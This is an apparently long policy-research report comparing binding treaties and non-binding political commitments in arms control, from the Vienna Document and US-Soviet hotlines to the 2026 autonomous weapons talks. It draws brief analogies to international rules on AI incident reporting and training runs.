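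Both sets of talks opened in Vienna in March 1989. All 35 CSCE states took part in the talks on confidence-building measures, but only the 23 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, took part in the talks on the treaty. The Vienna Document made military activity more visible, while the treaty set overall ceilings of 40,000 tanks, 60,000 armoured combat vehicles and 40,000 artillery pieces, as well as limits on aircraft and helicopters. Governments kept the two agreements separate for years afterwards. At their Istanbul summit in 1999, they issued a new Vienna Document together with two texts on the treaty. Ghebali, in *The Contribution of the Istanbul Document 1999 to European Security and Co-operation*, classes the two treaty texts as non-OSCE instruments.

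The political process still contributed to the treaty. In January 1989, the CSCE's review meeting in Vienna endorsed the treaty talks and placed them within the CSCE framework. The Stockholm agreement had already let foreign officers inspect forces on Soviet soil, which made it harder for Moscow to reject inspection in principle when the treaty talks began. But the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles was another precedent, with much more intrusive inspections. Negotiators had also been discussing cuts to forces in Central Europe since 1973, in separate talks that ended without a treaty. And Gorbachev's wish to reduce the Soviet army could explain the progress in both the political process and the treaty talks.

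Some ideas may have moved in the opposite direction. The Stockholm thresholds for notice counted only troops and tanks. The Vienna thresholds later added armoured vehicles and artillery, which the conventional forces treaty already limited. Open Skies owed less to Stockholm than that treaty did. President Eisenhower had proposed mutual observation flights in 1955, and President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, although by then the Stockholm inspections had given both sides some practice with flights over small areas.

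The Vienna Document was therefore not a stepping stone in the sense of a draft that later became law, but it probably helped the treaties a little by making inspection familiar and keeping the same governments in regular contact. There is also no sign that it was a substitute for treaties, because governments signed them while it was in place.

### A duty to answer within 48 hours

Most of the measures apply only above a numerical threshold, so a government can avoid them by staying just below it. In 1990 the drafters added a procedure with no numerical threshold, for "unusual and unscheduled" military activities. If forces are active outside their normal peacetime locations in a militarily significant way, another government that is worried can ask for an explanation. The state where the activity is taking place must reply within 48 hours. If the reply does not satisfy the government that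 asked, it can call a meeting with that state or with all the participating states, which must also be held within 48 hours. In the 1999 edition, governments added a final step in which two OSCE bodies jointly assess the situation and may recommend "halting activities that give rise to concern".

This duty has no legal force. The worried state triggers it, and the other state cannot escape it by denying that it has crossed a threshold. Governments could accept such an easy trigger because the consequence is light. They would be much less willing to let a rival's concern oblige them to stop a military operation or a large AI training run, and they would want an arbiter for a duty like that.

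States have used the procedure through to its later stages. The records of the OSCE's *55th Joint Meeting of the Forum for Security Cooperation* and *56th Joint Meeting of the Forum for Security Cooperation* both list a meeting of all participating states under it. Ukraine used the procedure in February 2022, as Russian forces massed around the country. According to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Vienna Document*, Ukraine asked Russia on 11 February to explain its military activities near the border and in occupied Crimea. Russia did not answer within 48 hours, and on 13 February Ukraine requested an emergency meeting. Russia began its full-scale invasion on 24 February.

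The Baltic states had meanwhile asked Belarus about an exercise on its territory. Belarus replied that the exercise was below the reporting threshold, which Estonian officials called insufficient. The threshold was irrelevant to the request, because the procedure covers unusual activity of any size. Russian troops later entered Ukraine from Belarus.

The deadline at least made Russia's silence a clear failure to comply, which a vaguer promise to consult would not have done. But other governments could already see the troops in satellite images, so they probably learned little from the missed deadline. A treaty probably would not have changed the outcome either, since the United Nations Charter, which legally binds Russia, already prohibited the invasion. A duty to explain can prevent a war that would start through misunderstanding, but it does little to stop a government that has decided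 to attack.

### Did the binding agreements last better?

Both treaties have lost major members. Russia suspended its participation in the conventional forces treaty in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, after which the NATO members suspended the treaty as well. The United States left Open Skies in November 2020 and Russia followed in December 2021, but the treaty remains in force among the other members. The Vienna Document, by contrast, still formally covers all 57 OSCE states, and the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) describes it as "applicable and politically binding" for all of them.

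That comparison makes the political text look better than it is. Russia had little reason to renounce the Vienna Document when it could leave a request unanswered and remain a participant. A treaty's members can ignore their duties too, as Russia did for sixteen years after suspending the conventional forces treaty, but both Russia and the United States eventually thought it worth formally withdrawing from treaties. This gave the other members some warning, because the conventional forces treaty requires 150 days' notice of withdrawal and Open Skies requires six months.

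The conventional forces treaty also achieved more while it worked. Its members destroyed or converted tens of thousands of weapons, whereas the Vienna Document did not require governments to give up any. When the treaty's members agreed on a revised version in 1999, they noted "the fulfilment of the objective" of getting below the original ceilings (Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, 2001).

The revised treaty shows the disadvantage of the binding form. It never entered into force, because NATO governments would not ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. The original therefore continued to divide Europe into two groups of states, one of which no longer existed as an alliance. Open Skies took almost ten years to take effect, while the Stockholm measures took a little over three months and the 2011 Vienna Document less than two weeks. Governments could also finish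 the 2011 edition, which the OSCE counted among its achievements, without first settling their dispute over the conventional forces treaty.

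## Notification and hotlines: US and Soviet risk-reduction agreements

The European measures stayed political commitments through every revision. The United States and the Soviet Union also promised to warn each other directly about nuclear dangers, but they put most of those promises in binding agreements. They set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit long-range missiles.

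### From a hotline to a duty to warn

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, letters between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. The following June their governments signed a memorandum that set up a direct link. Its text, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link*, required each government to keep its end of the link working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but did not require either to report anything. According to FAS's *Hotline*, the United States wanted to reserve the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement a "first step" and hoped that wider measures would follow.

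The U.S. State Department's text of the September 1971 *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* required the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other immediately about two kinds of events if they could create a risk of nuclear war: unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation, and unidentified objects detected by missile warning systems. Each country also had to give advance notice of missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction, though the agreement set no minimum notice period. Urgent messages would normally go by the hotline.

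The condition about risk works as a trigger, but there is no arbiter, so the country that has the information decides whether it must share it. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) recounts how the Soviet warning system mistakenly detected five American missiles in September 1983 and one officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. Moscow kept the incident secret for years and does not appear to have told Washington. It could have argued that a false alarm, once recognised, created no risk of war.

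The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow in May 1972, mostly to deal with ships and aircraft that came too close to one another. Crews had to signal what they were about to do, such as launch aircraft, and tell other vessels when submarines were exercising nearby. Russia Matters' *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* also lists a provision for radio warnings to mariners at least three to five days ahead. These warnings went to everyone at sea and did not have to name the danger, so a missile test might appear only as an area to avoid.

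The two navies also agreed to meet every year to review incidents. After sending a ship to watch a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea, the United States alleged six violations in eight days in April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We are not hearing about any fiftieth anniversary IncSea celebrations* (2022). The reviews continued after the Soviet Union dissolved, and U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017) reports that the American and Russian navies held their 2017 review in Rhode Island.

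The *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* of June 1973 required the United States and the Soviet Union to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" if a risk of nuclear war appeared, but it again required no reports. Its preamble cites a political forerunner, the Basic Principles of Relations, a declaration that President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had signed in Moscow a year earlier. The agreement was binding but hardly more precise than the declaration, and most of it describes attitudes and objectives. Four months after the agreement, the two countries came close to a clash over the Arab-Israeli war, and the United States put its forces on alert before it had answered a warning from Brezhnev.

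| Agreement | What a government had to report | How soon | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing specified | Not applicable | The other leader, by the direct link |
| Accidental war, 1971 | Unexplained nuclear incidents, unidentified objects on warning systems, launches towards the other country | Immediately; for launches, "in advance" | The other government, by hotline if urgent |
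| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Hazards to ships and aircraft on the high seas | Three to five days ahead | All mariners and pilots |
| Prevention of nuclear war, 1973 | Nothing, but it had to consult if war threatened | Immediately | The other government |
| Risk-reduction centres, 1987 | Launches already covered in 1971 and 1972 | As in those agreements | The centre in the other capital |
| Launch notification, 1988 | Every launch of a long-range land-based missile or a submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours ahead | The centre in the other capital |

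All six agreements were binding, including the one called a memorandum, which was published in the American government's treaty series (U.S. State Department, *Direct communications link, memorandum of understanding*, 1963). The United States registered the 1971 agreement with the United Nations (United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement on measures to reduce the risk of outbreak of nuclear war*, 1972). The 1987 and 1988 agreements require a country to give twelve months' notice before leaving. All six took effect on the day they were signed, without waiting for ratification, so Lipson's point about the speed of informal agreements doesn't apply here.

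### One sentence at Geneva

The risk-reduction centres are the best evidence that a political statement can help lead to a later agreement, because the record covers the whole process from an idea in Congress to a working institution.

In 1982 Senators Sam Nunn, John Warner and Henry Jackson proposed that the Pentagon study ways to reduce the risk of a nuclear confrontation, including a "crisis control center". The Pentagon reported in April 1983 that it was too early to propose one to Moscow. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984) explains that the Pentagon feared Soviet officials would use a centre for spying and disinformation, and that an extra layer of officials would slow decisions when speed mattered most. The Pentagon preferred smaller steps, such as adding a fax machine to the hotline.

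Nunn and Warner had meanwhile set up a working group of former officials and generals, including the former defence secretary James Schlesinger. In November 1983 the group proposed linked centres in Washington and Moscow, staffed around the clock, with liaison officers from the other side as a step towards joint staffing. A Senate resolution introduced the next February listed five possible functions for the centres, including explaining military activities that the other side might misread in a crisis, staying in contact if a third party threatened to use a nuclear weapon, and discussing nuclear doctrine. In April 1984 the State Department asked for a delay until the governments had explored the smaller steps, but the committee approved the resolution.

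When Reagan and Gorbachev met at Geneva in November 1985, they had a fairly detailed American proposal to draw on but used very little of it. In the joint statement, reproduced by the Reagan Library (1985), they "agreed to study the question at the expert level", taking account of the arms talks then under way. They named no functions or deadline and did not promise to build anything.

The experts met in May and August 1986. At their Reykjavik summit that October, the two leaders approved formal negotiations, which took two short rounds in January and May 1987. Ministers signed the agreement on 15 September 1987, and the centres opened the following April, according to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. The opening came less than two and a half years after the Geneva statement.

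The statement mainly gave officials permission to start. It committed the Soviet leader to a study and the Reagan administration to a subject that its own State Department had wanted to postpone the year before. The design came from the Senate and its experts. A White House announcement of May 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987) credits both the summit and the two senators. One phrase of the statement, "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", appears almost unchanged in the binding text, but only in the preamble.

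The centres might have existed without the Geneva summit. Expert talks do not need a summit, and Gorbachev's new interest in arms control could explain both the statement and the agreement, as it could at Stockholm. But a reluctant ministry finds it harder to shelve a subject that leaders have named in public. Promising a study also committed the two sides to so little that neither had much reason to object.

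The negotiators cut much of the original plan, and the centres did not manage crises or discuss doctrine. Some American commentators suspected the administration of shrinking the plan to limit Congress's influence on the negotiations. But Gottemoeller and Zhukov found CIA reports that the American delegation had suggested several roles for the centres, including notices of military exercises, while the Soviet delegation insisted on nuclear matters alone.

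### What the centres came to carry

At first the centres carried only launch notices that the two countries already owed each other under the 1971 and 1972 agreements. The 1987 agreement gave these notices a dedicated channel and allowed the countries to add others as they reached new agreements. They soon added the notices about inspections and compliance required by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF).

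The launch agreement of May 1988 required each side to announce the planned date, launch area and impact area of every test of a long-range missile. This closed gaps in the older rules, which had not required notice of a test that stayed inside Soviet territory, for example. For a launch from a submarine, the notice had to name only a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which kept the submarine's position fairly private. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* traces these rules to a proposal that Reagan made in 1982. Negotiators had already worked similar rules into the unfinished START treaty on long-range weapons, and in 1988 the United States suggested adopting them separately. START, signed in 1991, also required notice of the radio frequencies on which a test missile would broadcast its flight data.

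The rules on launch notices became stricter over twenty years. At first they covered only some launches and set no notice period. They later required a day's notice of all launches, and then technical data as well. Every stage was legally binding, and the governments learned how to write each new agreement by working under the previous one.

The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year. New START, the 2010 treaty that replaced START, later produced more than 25,000. The centre also handles messages sent under political commitments such as the Vienna Document. In 2022 it received 1,561 messages under that document and 891 from Russia under New START, according to figures its director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov. Staff translate and forward notices in the same way whether or not the underlying commitment is legally binding.

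It is hard to tell whether all these messages have prevented anything, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov admit that there is little public evidence of what the centres have averted. On 11 September 2001, the United States used the centre to tell Russia that it had raised its alert level because of the terrorist attacks, not because of Russia. Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with January 1995, when Norway told the Russian foreign ministry about a research rocket but the message never reached the military. Russian radar operators saw the launch, and President Yeltsin put the nuclear forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Russian centre would have passed the notice on, which is plausible, but Gottemoeller led the American negotiators on New START and is not a neutral judge of such arrangements.

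The channel has at least survived bad relations. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, but both countries pledged to keep using the centres for launch notices under the 1988 agreement.

### Why the political stage was so short

The Geneva statement and the Basic Principles of 1972 each came less than two years before a binding agreement, but no similar statement preceded the 1971 agreement. Two working groups in the talks on limiting nuclear weapons (SALT) drafted it, along with an agreement to improve the hotline, and the US and Soviet governments signed both.

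Guzman and Meyer's reasoning would suggest that non-binding statements could have achieved much of what these agreements did. Neither superpower wanted a war by accident, and neither gained much by hiding a test launch that the other would probably detect. They may have chosen binding agreements because these were hardly any harder to make. The duties were light, and presidents could accept them without a ratification fight. The speed of the 1987 agreement is therefore a better guide to how quickly governments might accept a duty to report AI incidents or a new level of research automation than to how quickly they might accept a duty to halt training runs.

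### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

The United States and the Soviet Union made some of their largest nuclear reductions without an agreement. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the nuclear warheads of its short-range land-based missiles. It would also take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships and attack submarines. Bush called on the Soviet Union to do the same, but did not wait for negotiations. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992. Under these announcements, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, the two sides took thousands of weapons out of service.

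Bush acted this way because he was short of time. START had taken nine years to negotiate, and the Soviet Union broke up within three months of his speech, with nuclear weapons spread across several of its republics. Both governments also wanted these reductions. American commanders had little use for nuclear artillery in a united Germany, and Moscow wanted its weapons back on Russian soil. So the reductions, though large, were perhaps not deep in Downs and colleagues' sense.

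Neither side could inspect the other's stocks of short-range nuclear weapons. In 2004 an American official complained that Russia had not kept all its promises, and the Russian foreign ministry replied that the promises had been goodwill gestures, not obligations. No treaty on these weapons followed. The initiatives may have made one less urgent, but small warheads are also very hard to count, and Russia came to rely on them more as its conventional forces declined. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that a senior American official, speaking in February 2026, called Russia's lead in such weapons an "intolerable disadvantage".

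Reciprocal restraint also depends on the other side responding. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired. The United States had not formally replied when it expired on 5 February 2026. Russia's foreign minister then said that his country would respect the limits for as long as the United States did, so each side has to guess what the other will do.

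### The United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have tried several of the same measures with much less success. In January 1998 their defence ministers signed a binding agreement on military safety at sea. It provided for yearly consultations and working groups, but set no rules for encounters between ships or aircraft.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for eleven days. Chinese officials left the American embassy's calls unanswered for hours. The two sides did not hold a special meeting under the 1998 agreement until September.

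In 2014 the US and Chinese defence ministries added two non-binding memoranda. One encouraged them to notify each other of major military activities, and the other set out rules of behaviour for encounters at sea, extended to aircraft a year later. The memoranda were more specific than the binding agreement of 1998, but they did not make military contacts more dependable. In August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between commanders and the maritime safety meetings. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In November 2023 the two presidents agreed to restore military contacts.

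Legal force does not explain the difference, since China suspended meetings under a binding agreement as readily as it ignored hotline calls. Chinese officials have long objected that safety rules make American forces more comfortable operating near China's coast, and they withdraw military contact when relations sour. They may also be reluctant to answer a call before their leaders have settled on a position. Gottemoeller and Zhukov recommend routine notices, which staff can send in an agreed format without asking permission each time. The US-Chinese channel for AI incidents under discussion in 2026 would likewise be of little use if it opened only in a crisis.

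China accepts some notification arrangements. It has exchanged military data with Russia and Central Asian neighbours under agreements from 1996 and 1997, and it has a launch notification agreement with Russia but not with the United States. On 6 July 2026 it fired a ballistic missile from a submarine into the Pacific, and an American official complained that China had given only a few hours' notice and too little detail, according to AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026).

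The following month, 41 governments, including the United States, responded with a joint statement at a disarmament conference in Geneva (Finnish Foreign Ministry, *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, 2026). They asked every country that launches ballistic missiles to give at least 24 hours' notice, as Washington and Moscow had bound themselves to do in 1988. They also cited the Hague Code of Conduct, a political commitment on missile launches with 145 participating countries.

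China's ambassador answered that the code was voluntary and that China had never joined it and had given notice as a gesture of goodwill, as reported in Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026). Russia's foreign ministry said it did not consider the appeal addressed to Russia, according to Vedomosti's *МИД заявил о несостоятельности призывов США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

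## Why some non-binding texts became treaties and others took a treaty's place

The American and Soviet governments put most of their promises to warn each other straight into binding agreements, so we can learn little from those agreements about how a political text becomes law. Five cases involving many more governments are a better guide. In each, some governments wanted a treaty and others refused one, and diplomats worked on a non-binding text in the meantime. Governments later adopted treaties on outer space and nuclear accidents, but have so far adopted none on forests, conduct in space or autonomous weapons.

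| Case | Who wanted a treaty | Who refused | What the non-binding text contained | What happened next | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer space, 1963 | The Soviet Union, later both superpowers | The United States, at first | Nine legal principles, and a separate call to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Just over three years |
| Nuclear accidents, 1985 | Some experts before Chernobyl, nearly every government after it | Governments generally, before Chernobyl | Which accidents to report, to whom and with what information | Convention on Early Notification, 1986 | Under two years |
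| Forests, 1992 | Western governments; later Canada, the EU and Malaysia | Malaysia, India and other developing countries; later the United States and Brazil | National control over forests, general aims for managing them | Another non-binding text, 2007 | Fifteen years, no treaty |
| Conduct in space, 2008 | Russia and China, who proposed a treaty on space weapons | The United States | Avoiding damage to satellites, notice of manoeuvres, consultation | Talks collapsed in 2015 | Seven years, nothing adopted |
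| Autonomous weapons, 2019 | A majority of the governments taking part | The United States and Russia, among others | Eleven principles, mostly restating existing law | More drafting, until 2028 | Seven years so far |

### Outer space: two resolutions and a treaty

In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union wanted the basic rules for space in a treaty, while the United States preferred a United Nations General Assembly resolution, which would not be legally binding. The Soviet Union also refused to discuss keeping weapons out of space unless the United States gave up its missile bases abroad.

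The Soviet position changed after August 1963, when the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. In September the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the General Assembly that his government was ready to agree not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, replied that the United States had no intention of putting them there either. The two governments did not sign an agreement, but on 17 October the Assembly unanimously welcomed both pledges and called on all states to keep such weapons out of orbit. On 13 December it unanimously adopted a declaration of nine legal principles for space. It also recommended that governments consider putting such principles into an international agreement later.

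All nine principles reappear in the Outer Space Treaty, some of them almost word for word. Any country may explore space, none may claim the Moon, and each government is responsible for what its agencies and companies do in space. The October resolution supplied the wording of the treaty's best-known duty, to keep "nuclear weapons or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" out of orbit. The negotiators added bans on military bases and weapons tests on the Moon, and a right for countries to visit one another's stations there, but they did not provide for inspecting satellites.

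The earlier texts saved time. President Johnson proposed a treaty on the Moon and other celestial bodies in May 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts on the same day in June, and they had settled the text by December. The United States accepted the Soviet view that the treaty should cover all of space. The remaining arguments were about new matters, such as visits to lunar stations and the use of military staff, and the negotiators had little need to reopen the principles of 1963.

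It is less clear that the treaty depended on them. Both superpowers wanted further arms control agreements after the test ban, and both expected to land on the Moon within a few years. Keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit, the treaty's main duty, also required little sacrifice, since a bomb in orbit would have been slower to use and harder to aim than a missile on the ground. By Downs and colleagues' measure, the treaty was shallow when the two governments signed it. It may be deeper now. In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied. That April, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. The treaty has no arbiter to settle the dispute.

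### Nuclear accidents: what Chernobyl added

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 prompted discussion of new conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that deals with nuclear safety and inspections. But governments would accept only guidelines. The IAEA published one set in 1984, on helping a country after an accident, and another in 1985, on which events to report and what to tell neighbouring countries.

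Reactor number four at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told nobody abroad. On the morning of 28 April, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant set off radiation alarms with contamination from outside the plant. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening, after Swedish diplomats began asking questions. The guidelines had been in place for fifteen months and had made no visible difference.

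Governments then moved quickly. The leaders of seven large industrial democracies called for a reporting convention on 5 May, and Gorbachev proposed an international warning system in a television address on 14 May. A week later the IAEA's board arranged for experts to draft two conventions, one on notification and one on assistance. The experts worked from the existing guidelines and finished in four weeks. The IAEA's member states adopted both texts on 26 September, and the notification convention took effect a month later because it needed the consent of only three states.

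Much of the treaty's content came from the guidelines: the idea of an accident that matters to other countries, contact points chosen in advance, and a standard list of facts to send, such as the time, the place, the likely cause and the weather. Chernobyl led states to make these rules legally binding. It also persuaded the Soviet Union, which had the most to hide and now had a reputation to repair, to support a duty it had just shown it would not observe voluntarily.

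Of these five cases, the convention is the closest to a triggered agreement. A member has almost no duties until an accident sends, or may send, radioactive material across a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". It must then notify the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith". Crossing the threshold therefore has a legally binding consequence, but the threshold is not numerical, and the government responsible for the plant is the first to judge whether an accident has crossed it. If a dispute is still unsettled after a year, either side can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but a member can opt out of this when it joins, as the Soviet Union did. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers promised to report those voluntarily.

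This arrangement's weakness showed in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no government ever reported an accident. A government could similarly deny that an AI milestone had been reached.

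How much credit the guidelines deserve is debatable. After Chernobyl, governments would almost certainly have written a notification treaty even without them, though it might have taken another year, and by then some of the urgency would have gone. In terms of the earlier calculation, the accident raised both the danger a treaty would avert and the political credit for signing one, while the guidelines had already made a treaty easier to reach. But shocks don't reliably produce treaties, and Three Mile Island led only to the guidelines. The main difference was probably that fallout from Chernobyl landed on a dozen or more other countries, whose voters wanted to know why nobody had told them.

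### Forests: who was refusing?

At their 1990 summit in Houston, the leaders of the same seven industrial democracies said they were ready to negotiate an agreement on the world's forests and complete it by 1992. Governments opened the climate and biodiversity treaties for signature that year at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Malaysia and India led developing countries' resistance to the forest agreement. They saw it as a plan by rich countries, which had cleared much of their own forest long before, to restrict the use of tropical timber without paying for the lost income.

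The result was the Forest Principles, whose official title begins "Non-legally binding authoritative statement of principles". They affirm each country's sovereign right to exploit its own forests and recommend in general terms that it manage them sustainably. They set no targets or dates, but governments promised to keep the principles under review to see whether further cooperation was needed.

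In this first round, opponents had made clear well before Rio that they would not accept a convention, and the principles were what remained after it failed. The following fifteen years are harder to interpret because several governments changed sides. Malaysia came to support a convention, as did Canada, which has a large timber industry and wanted common standards. The United States, which had backed the idea under the first President Bush, turned against it. Brazil remained opposed. Many environmental groups also gave up on a convention in the 1990s, fearing that timber exporters would write a weak one and use it to make logging look respectable.

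Meanwhile, an intergovernmental panel and then a forum produced more than 270 proposals for action between 1995 and 2000. The United Nations Forum on Forests, which replaced them, had to consider within five years whether to recommend a legal framework. Its members could not agree to recommend one and instead wrote a second non-binding text, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2007. That text was somewhat firmer in content than the first. It set four global objectives, including reversing the loss of forest cover, and asked governments to report on their progress.

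The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov has argued that governments created the Forum because they felt obliged to be seen cooperating, and that they designed it to do very little. If he is right, the talks took a treaty's place by letting governments that didn't want one avoid saying so. The argument has some merit, because a government under pressure over deforestation could point to the next session. But the United States and Brazil would still have opposed a convention if the Forum had never met, and a treaty without them would have left out two of the largest forest countries. European governments tried to negotiate a forest treaty among themselves from 2011 and gave up in 2013, which suggests that the subject was difficult even for supporters. The non-binding texts may have relieved some of the pressure, but there is little evidence that they stopped a treaty that would otherwise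 have been agreed.

### A code of conduct that nobody adopted

In January 2007 China destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile, leaving thousands of fragments in orbit. A year later Russia and China proposed a treaty against weapons in space. The United States rejected it, arguing that nobody could verify compliance and that it would still allow missiles fired from the ground, such as the one China had tested. In December 2008 the European Union offered a non-binding code of conduct as a more modest alternative. Signatories would avoid damaging satellites except for safety, to reduce debris or in self-defence. They would also give notice of risky manoeuvres and consult one another about problems.

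The code was not especially demanding, and it failed largely because of how the EU drafted and negotiated it. The EU's members wrote the first draft among themselves and then asked other governments to support it. Indian officials and commentators complained that Europe had consulted India too late. The United States announced in 2012 that it would not sign the European draft but would help to develop an international version. The EU then held open consultations in Kyiv, Bangkok and Luxembourg. In July 2015 it invited governments to New York for what it hoped would be the final negotiation, and more than a hundred came. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa objected that the meeting had no mandate from the General Assembly, and some delegations disliked the code's reference to self-defence. The meeting became another consultation instead of a negotiation, and the process ended there.

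Governments never adopted the code, so it cannot have satisfied anyone's demand for a treaty. The Russian and Chinese proposal was already stalled in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that decides by consensus and has not produced a treaty since 1996. Russia and China may still have feared that a successful Western code would make their proposed treaty look unnecessary. This fear could explain some of their complaints about procedure, though India and Brazil made the same complaints without having a treaty to protect.

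A much narrower pledge was later more successful than the European code. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of missiles against satellites, and in December 155 countries voted in the General Assembly to call on others to do the same. The pledge covered one act that outsiders can see, whereas the European code had asked governments to agree on how to behave in space generally, through a process that many of them did not see as their own.

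### Autonomous weapons: seven years after the guiding principles

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. Members can add protocols on particular weapons, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a precedent for banning a weapon before any army has used it.

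In 2019 the members adopted eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that governments should review new weapons before deploying them. Very little of this was new law. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to write "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left the legal form open (United Nations, 2025). Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, noted that this was not a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and that a handful of military powers had repeatedly blocked one.

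The experts agreed on their elements in early September 2026. The elements describe the weapons in question, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this description a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese account based on the conference documents, they also include limits on the types of target and on how long and how widely a weapon may operate, a way to switch it off where feasible, and precautions against operators trusting the machine too much. The elements are considerably more specific than the 2019 principles, so the content has hardened. It could have hardened further, but the United States and Russia had several safeguards removed, including a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised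 in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

The members began their five-yearly review conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and had to decide what to do with these elements. The American delegation wanted a non-binding text because governments could update it easily and apply it without waiting for ratification. Lipson gives a similar explanation of why states choose informal agreements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol within a year.

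| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Days of meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| The seven states | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal form | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

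The conference opened with a dispute over the rights of observers, which Arete News reported that day in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the text changed in closed meetings on the final night. Supporters of a treaty first replaced "protocol" with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three the prohibitions had been removed and the experts were to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

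Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but other accounts agree about the result. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the adopted final document does not contain the word "negotiate". The experts will recommend in 2028 whether their text should become a binding protocol.

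Three weeks earlier, on 29 October, the General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the convention's members to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also reports 163 votes in favour in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

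The vote overstates support for a treaty, because an instrument need not be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites the coalition's own count of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The majority is also not growing. The Assembly's December 2024 resolution passed by 166 to 3, as Human Rights Watch reported, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 to 6.

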